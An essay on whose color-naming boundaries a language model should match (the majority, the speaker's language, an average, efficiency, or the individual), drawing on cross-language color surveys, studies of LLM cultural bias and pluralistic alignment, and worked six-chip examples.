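Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, asked 2,280 online speakers of 22 languages to name color chips. Each person named a random 50 of the 330 chips, using single everyday words. Agreement between these groups of speakers, measured by the Adjusted Rand Index, averaged 0.64, compared with 0.43 between languages in the World Color Survey (WCS). Agreement between the new groups and the WCS languages averaged 0.30. A model could therefore match most internet users fairly well and still match most WCS languages poorly. Part of this gap may come from the method, since the new participants viewed the colors on their own uncalibrated screens, while the WCS speakers viewed physical chips.

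The table shows how closely some of the new groups agreed with English speakers:

| Compared with English speakers | ARI |
|---|---|
| A second group of English speakers | 0.70 |
| Dutch speakers | 0.70 |
| Italian speakers | 0.59 |
| Russian speakers | 0.55 |
| Japanese speakers | 0.42 |

Dutch speakers agreed with English speakers about as well as two groups of English speakers agreed with each other, so a model with English boundaries would probably serve Dutch speakers well. It would serve Italian and Russian speakers less well. The Japanese figure is hard to interpret because agreement between random halves of the Japanese group was only 0.43. In the Japanese mode map, two written forms of the word for green also count as different colors, one with 47 chips and the other with 29.

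English speakers aren't quite a single target either. Mylonas and colleagues found that covering the whole range of colors takes 47 names in American English but 32 in British English. The centers of the basic categories hardly differ between the two, by about 1.6 units on average in a color space where a difference of 1 is just noticeable. A community's boundaries can also move within decades, as those of Nafaanra speakers did.

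### Two communities and six chips

Suppose that six chips run from green to blue. Speakers in community A call the first two green and the rest blue, while speakers in community B call the first four green. They disagree only about chips 3 and 4. The table shows how many chips a model would misname for each community, depending on where it puts its own boundary:

| Model's boundary | Misnamed for A | Misnamed for B | Average if 60% of users are in A |
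|---|---|---|---|
| After chip 2 (A's boundary) | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.8 |
| After chip 3 (the midpoint) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1.0 |
| After chip 4 (B's boundary) | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1.2 |
| Adapted to the speaker | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

If *a* is the share of users who belong to A, a model that uses A's boundary misnames an average of 2(1 − *a*) chips per user, while a model that uses the midpoint always misnames one. A's boundary therefore has the lowest average error of any fixed boundary if A has more than half of the users. The midpoint has the lowest worst-case error across the two communities, but neither community draws its boundary there. A model can avoid errors for both communities only by adapting its boundary to the speaker.

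This counts every error equally. We could instead weight each error by the chip's distance from the speaker's own boundary. Chip 3 is 1.5 steps inside B's green and chip 4 is half a step inside it, so A's boundary gives a B speaker a total error of 2 steps. The midpoint gives every speaker a total error of only half a step. A's boundary therefore has the lowest average error only if more than three quarters of users are A speakers. The case for a compromise gets stronger as large errors are given more weight.

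### The majority or English

A developer who has to choose one set of boundaries could reasonably use those of the largest group of users, because that gives the lowest average error. For many products, that group would be English speakers. A fixed system is also predictable, so a Russian speaker who knew that a store used English color words could learn to adjust for the difference.

But the majority in a model's training data may not be the majority of its users, let alone of people worldwide. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, criticized researchers for comparing models with "humans" without saying which ones. They gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay and farthest from those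 of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, GPT's answers tended to be less similar to those of people in nations more culturally distant from the United States (a correlation of −0.70).

These questions were about values and attitudes, so the result doesn't show that models' color boundaries are American. Niedermann and colleagues found that GPT-4's color names differed from those of English speakers. The speakers mostly used basic terms, while GPT-4 also used words such as "bronze", "olive" and "burgundy". A developer who relies on a model's default color boundaries therefore shouldn't assume that they match those of English speakers or any other population.

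Still, some default is unavoidable. A manufacturer that prints one English label for curtains sold in twenty countries can't adapt it to each reader. In such cases, it is sensible to use the color boundaries of the largest group of readers, especially if the others can see the curtains as well as the label.

### The speaker's own language community

People usually choose words so that others who speak their language will understand them. A customer who writes in Russian learned what *goluboy* means from Russian speakers, so their usage is the natural standard for the answer. In the six-chip example, following this standard is the policy that misnames none of the chips.

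A common objection is that models can't reliably match the boundaries of the language they are answering in. GPT-4 uses that language's color names but doesn't always apply them where its speakers do. When Niedermann and colleagues asked it for color names in German, *türkis* (turquoise) was its most common answer for 55 chips, more than any other name. Among German speakers, *türkis* was not the most common name for any chip, while *grün* (green) was the most common for 87 and *blau* (blue) for 71. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* had earlier reported that GPT-4 put the Russian boundary between light and dark blue in a different place from Russian speakers.

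Naming a country in the prompt isn't enough to make models match its people's values, and it may not be enough to make them match its people's color boundaries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as a "typical person" and found that the answers fell in the Catholic European part of a standard map of world cultures. When the prompt named a country, the answers consistently fell short of that country's position on the map.

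These are failures of current models, and they don't justify aiming at something else. There is also evidence that models can follow a language in some respects. Vietnamese *xanh* covers both green and blue, and people and GPT-4 each used it for more than 40% of the chips. This result needs some caution, because Vietnamese speakers often separate the two colors by adding another word, as in *xanh lá cây* ("leaf *xanh*") for green, and the study accepted only single words.

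A further objection to matching a community's values is that some of its norms may be wrong. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), whose title refers to Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies, gave World Values Survey questions to five models. It examined whether models whose answers were closer to those of less-WEIRD populations also violated human rights more often, and it argues for balancing global diversity against protecting those rights. Color naming rarely affects anyone's rights, so deferring to the speaker's community is much easier to defend for color than for moral questions.

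### An average over languages

Averaging over languages would keep English from dominating just because it has so much text online. It would also reduce the influence of historical accidents in any one language and make what languages have in common easier to see.

But the averaged system may be one that no one uses, as the midpoint in the six-chip example shows. If one language has a single word for green and blue and another has two, there is no midpoint to take, because only the second language has a boundary between them. The average also depends on which languages are included. The 110 WCS languages had the equivalent of 5.7 equally common color terms on average, and the new groups had 8.5, so averaging the WCS languages would produce a coarser system than averaging the new groups.

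An average across languages can still be useful as a reference. For each pair of neighboring chips, a researcher could calculate the share of languages with a boundary between them. If a model put a boundary where almost no language has one, that would suggest a fault in the model, even if the researcher had no data on the user's language. A developer building a system for a language that no one has studied could start from this average and correct it as speakers point out errors. But if a population's boundaries differ from the average, I would not call a model accurate for that population because it matched the average.

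### Any efficient system

On another view, a model's color categories are good enough if they are efficient, even if no community uses them. This standard favors no particular culture, and it rules out systems that give one name to unrelated colors.

However, efficiency isn't even enough to decide between the systems of communities A and B. The two systems are mirror images, with two chips in one category and four in the other. They are equally efficient if speakers need all six chips equally often and the blur in their beliefs is symmetrical. Yet a model with A's system misnames a third of the chips for B.

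Efficiency is a better target when no one has settled on the words yet. Two warehouse robots that exchange messages only with each other could use any efficient set of color signals, and so could a company inventing codes for a new range of paints. But when a person asks for "green", the word already has a use that the model has to learn.

### Perceptual distance without names

A model could also avoid color names and measure how different two colors look. If a customer uploads a photograph of a cushion and asks for matching curtains, the store can rank its curtains by CIELAB distance from the cushion. A Russian speaker and an English speaker would get the same ranking, and neither would have to accept the other's categories.

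But most requests are in words, and a table of distances doesn't specify where "green" ends. Current language models would also be a poor source of the distances, since Loyola and colleagues found that the models' agreement with CIELAB is weakest near the output. A store could calculate the distances with the CIELAB formula instead.

Some researchers would also question whether perception is neutral between languages. In *Lexical color categories in balanced proficient bilinguals*, a study of words for blue, Simoncelli and Kihlstedt (2025) start from the view that a language's color words influence perception. Given the mixed results on Russian blues, any such influence would probably be a minor problem for a store that ranks curtains.

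Ranking by perceptual distance can make a boundary less important. A search for green curtains could rank them by distance from the best example of green and let the customer decide where to stop. The best example still has to come from some community, but best examples differ less between languages than boundaries do.

### The individual speaker

Even a perfect model of English would misname some colors for a particular customer buying curtains, because English speakers disagree with one another. Since the curtains have to satisfy that customer, the model should match the customer's own color boundaries.

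Such differences are probably common well beyond color. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. They then looked for groups whose answers differed by more than this inconsistency could explain. With about 100 people per concept, they estimated 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. People also tended to overestimate how many others would agree with them, so a customer may not realize that "green" needs explanation.

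But an individual's boundaries can be hard to identify. *Centroid analysis* describes a study of 500 Reddit users in which word meanings differed between people and also between topics in the same person's writing. A customer might call the same fabric green in a garden and blue in a bathroom. Learning anyone's color boundaries would also take many examples, and most customers will not label 330 color chips to provide them.

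Matching an individual user's color boundaries is sometimes the wrong goal. A blind person who wants to wear green to an event needs to know what the other guests will call the shirt. If the model has learned that this person uses "green" unusually broadly and answers in those terms, the person could end up in a shirt that the other guests wouldn't call green.

As a reasonable compromise, a model could start with the language community's boundaries and adjust them when a user corrects it, but only for requests where that user is the judge. The adjustment doesn't have to be complete. *Avoiding Conflict*, which is about how speakers coordinate without sharing the same concepts, discusses the division of linguistic labor, in which experts in a subject know its words better than others do. A customer may be happy to let a decorator decide what counts as teal. People playing the color communication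 game also often understood names they didn't use themselves.

### The difficulties of adapting to a speaker

Adapting makes no errors in the six-chip example only because the model always knows which community the user belongs to. If it instead guesses wrongly for a share *e* of the users in each community, the average error is 2*e*, because each wrong guess misnames 2 chips. Using A's boundary for everyone gives an average error of 2(1 − *a*), so adapting has a lower average only if *e* is less than 1 − *a*.

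If 90% of users are in A, for example, a model that uses A's boundary for everyone misnames 0.2 chips per user on average. A model that guesses each user's population, and is wrong 15% of the time, misnames 0.3. But guessing lowers the average for B's speakers from 2 chips to 0.3, while raising it for A's speakers from 0 to 0.3. A developer could reasonably prefer guessing because it spares a small group from much larger errors.

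The language of a request is usually the best clue to the speaker's community, better than the speaker's country. In the Kazakh university study by Toganas and colleagues, a model that assumed Kazakh because the speakers were in Kazakhstan would have picked the wrong language for about 94% of the responses. Seven responses mixed languages.

Matching the boundaries of the language a person is writing in may not be enough if that person speaks more than one. A Greek speaker who writes in English might use "blue" as English speakers do or apply it mainly to the colors Greek calls *ble*. PsyPost's *Bilinguals perceive shades differently based on which language they are using* describes research in which the language bilingual people were using affected how they perceived colors. If their naming also changes, a model would need different boundaries for the same person depending on the language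 in use. Akvile Sinkeviciute, who worked on the study, told PsyPost that researchers should also test people who speak three or more languages with different numbers of basic color words.

Many languages have too little data for a model to adapt to. In *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages* (2019), McCarthy, Wu and colleagues collected dictionary translations of color words for 2,491 languages and dialects. They translated English color words into each language and back. "Green" came back as "green" 3,786 times, as "unripe" 468 times and as "blue" 242 times. These results suggest which languages might have a word that covers both green and blue, but a dictionary can't show which color chips the word applies to.

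Translating between vocabularies of very different sizes also loses information. Mylonas and colleagues found that Himba speakers need only seven names to cover the range of colors, and that one of these, *burou*, corresponds to nine English names, from "teal" to "navy blue". A model that translates all nine as *burou* may be correct, but someone who reads only the Himba text can't tell which shade the English writer meant. When translating *burou* into English, the model can't choose between the nine names without seeing the color.

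Finally, the best data may be out of date, since the WCS data come from the 1970s. Niedermann and colleagues cite research showing that the Japanese color vocabulary changed considerably in less than fifty years. Their method is a practical way to update the data, at least for languages with many internet users. They collected an average of 13 answers per chip in each group without asking anyone to name more than 50 chips. But they had too few languages from Africa and South America, and unwritten languages may still need fieldwork.

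### Disagreement within a language

A model that has identified the right language still has to represent disagreement among its speakers. If 13 of 24 English speakers call a chip green and 11 call it blue, a search tool that stores only the most common name would leave curtains of that color out of a search for blue curtains. A tool that stores how many speakers chose each name could include them in searches for either color, ranked below clearer examples.

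For this reason, a model should know how often people use each name, not just which name is most common. But it need not choose its answers at random in those proportions. Always giving the most common name agrees with individual speakers more often, and it gives a customer who asks twice about the same curtains the same answer.

Models may be poor at reproducing how much people's answers vary. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested ten language models with about 7 billion parameters each on the colors that people associate with 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The researchers simulated 150 people with each model and asked each simulated person twice. They then compared the distance between one person's two colors with the distance between different people's colors. If the distance between people is much larger, individuals have distinct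 associations.

Among real people, the two distances differed by about 22 CIELAB units on average, and no model came close. Models with additional training on human or AI preferences, which developers use to make answers more helpful and safe, generally had even less variety. Giving the simulated people different ages, jobs and hometowns increased variety less than adding irrelevant or scrambled text to the prompt, so any variety the models gained probably had little to do with how real people differ. These are small models, and associations differ from boundaries, but *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* also found that models' survey answers were much more concentrated than people's.

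### Knowing several systems and choosing one to speak

A person who speaks Russian and English knows two color systems but has to choose one when naming a shirt. A model could represent hundreds of systems and would also have to use one when naming a color. Much of the disagreement over whose boundaries a model should match goes away if we separate which systems it represents from which one it uses. There is little reason to limit a model to representing one population's system, and the best choice of words depends on who is listening and why.

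The choice is often easier when the model is interpreting a color word than when it is using one. Suppose a customer from an unknown community asks for green curtains, and the store's curtains match our six chips. The model can show chips 1 to 4, which include everything that A or B would call green. A customer from A can ignore the two extra pairs. If the model has to describe chip 3 without knowing the customer's community, any single color word might be misunderstood, but it could say "between green and blue" or show a picture.

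Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to reflect people who disagree. They were mainly concerned with values and opinions, but all three apply to color:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | For our blue-green chip |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers | "Some people would call this green and others blue" |
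| Steerable | Answers from a perspective the user specifies | Gives the name a Russian speaker would use |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Says "green" as often as English speakers do |

Overton pluralism suits a color chip near a boundary but would be unhelpful for a clear green. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, where a model presents an unreasonable answer as if it had real support. Listing "blue" as a possible name for the color of grass would be false balance. Steerable pluralism suits a translator or a store with customers in many countries. It risks stereotyping, because a prompt such as "answer as a Russian speaker" can hide differences among Russian speakers.

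Distributional pluralism is useful to a researcher simulating a color survey, but usually not to a customer. It also requires a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask what that population would be for a general system such as ChatGPT. They report evidence that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism, which is consistent with the results of Murthy and colleagues.

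Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, separate what a model should do about disagreement from whose judgments count. They show why both matter with a hypothetical example, adapted here to color. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second call a chip green. A model reverses these figures, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall figure of 50% matches the combined population exactly, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A good match with all English speakers could hide the same kind of error for, say, American and British speakers.

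Researchers disagree about whether adapting a model to one person counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate aim, because predicting one person's preferences well doesn't show that a model represents a population. Their distinction seems worth keeping for color, because the blind person choosing a shirt needs a model that matches the population's color boundaries, even if it already predicts that person's preferences well.

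### Whether a closer match is always better

A closer match to one community can be a worse match to another. If a model's boundary is midway between those of communities A and B, and it misnames one chip for each, moving the boundary to match A's corrects the error for A but adds a second error for B. There is also reason to doubt that a closer match is always better, even when the model has only one target community.

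Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied how well a model can learn a new category from a few examples. They measured representational alignment by whether a model and people agree on questions such as whether one object is closer to a second or to a third. Suppose that a teacher describes a new object through such comparisons, and that the student's own representation reverses a share ε of them. The number of comparisons the student needs is then proportional to

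1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)]

A student who disagrees with the teacher on 10% of comparisons needs about 1.9 times as many as one who always agrees. At 25% disagreement, the student needs about 5.3 times as many. At 50%, no number is enough, because the comparisons carry no information. But at 90%, the student again needs 1.9 times as many, because it can learn to reverse the teacher's answers. The relationship between alignment and learning is therefore U-shaped.

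The researchers tested this with 491 vision models and over 425,000 human similarity judgments. Models with high or low alignment learned better from a few examples than those in the middle, and the most aligned models did best. The pattern was similar for photographs chosen because they fool most models. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models were right on 60% of these photographs, the five closest to average alignment on 10%, and the five least aligned on 31%.

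The experiment supports the general shape the theory predicts, but it isn't a close test. In the formula, learning is hardest when agreement is at chance. The researchers instead looked for the low point in learning at the average alignment of the 491 models, which may not be at chance. They also compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides alignment, and alignment explained only about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example.

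The low end of the U is also of little use to a customer. If a model called every green chip "blue" and every blue chip "green", someone who knew about the swap could easily correct its answers. If its developer then fixed a random half of them, the model would match people better but be less useful to that person, who could no longer tell which answers to reverse. An ordinary customer, who doesn't know about the swap, would be better off after the partial fix. When a model names colors for strangers, matching their usage more closely is almost always an improvement.

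Human categories aren't the right standard for some other tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples of problems where a model should follow the laws of the system being studied. A machine that checks whether two rolls of curtain fabric came from the same batch of dye should detect color differences that shoppers would never name. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also point out that they compared models with the combined judgments of a large group, which may not represent any one of its members.

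### Whether models change people's own color names

Human boundaries could also shift toward a model's, although this report has so far treated them as fixed. People pick up words from what they read, and many now read a great deal of text written by models. If German speakers began to copy GPT-4's use of *türkis*, its agreement with them would improve without any change to the model.

Sorensen and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Krügel and others and by Jakesch and others, as evidence that inconsistent or opinionated advice from models affects users' judgments. This makes it more plausible that models also affect how people use words, but adopting an opinion is different from moving the boundary of an everyday word.

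The history of color words suggests that outside influence can change how people name colors, though probably slowly. Niedermann and colleagues mention a proposal that Japanese is borrowing "pink" from English as a basic color term. All their participants used the internet, yet they still found clear differences between the 22 languages, so years of exposure to global media had not made people's color names the same. They tested each language only once, so they can't tell whether the differences are shrinking or whether chatbots are contributing.

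An experiment could test whether people's color boundaries shift toward those of the AI assistant they use. Researchers could have people name color chips, randomly assign them to assistants that put the boundary between green and blue in different places, and have them name the chips again after several months. If their boundaries did shift this way, developers would have a further reason to adapt to each language, because a single default used by hundreds of millions of people could gradually change the languages it was supposed to match.
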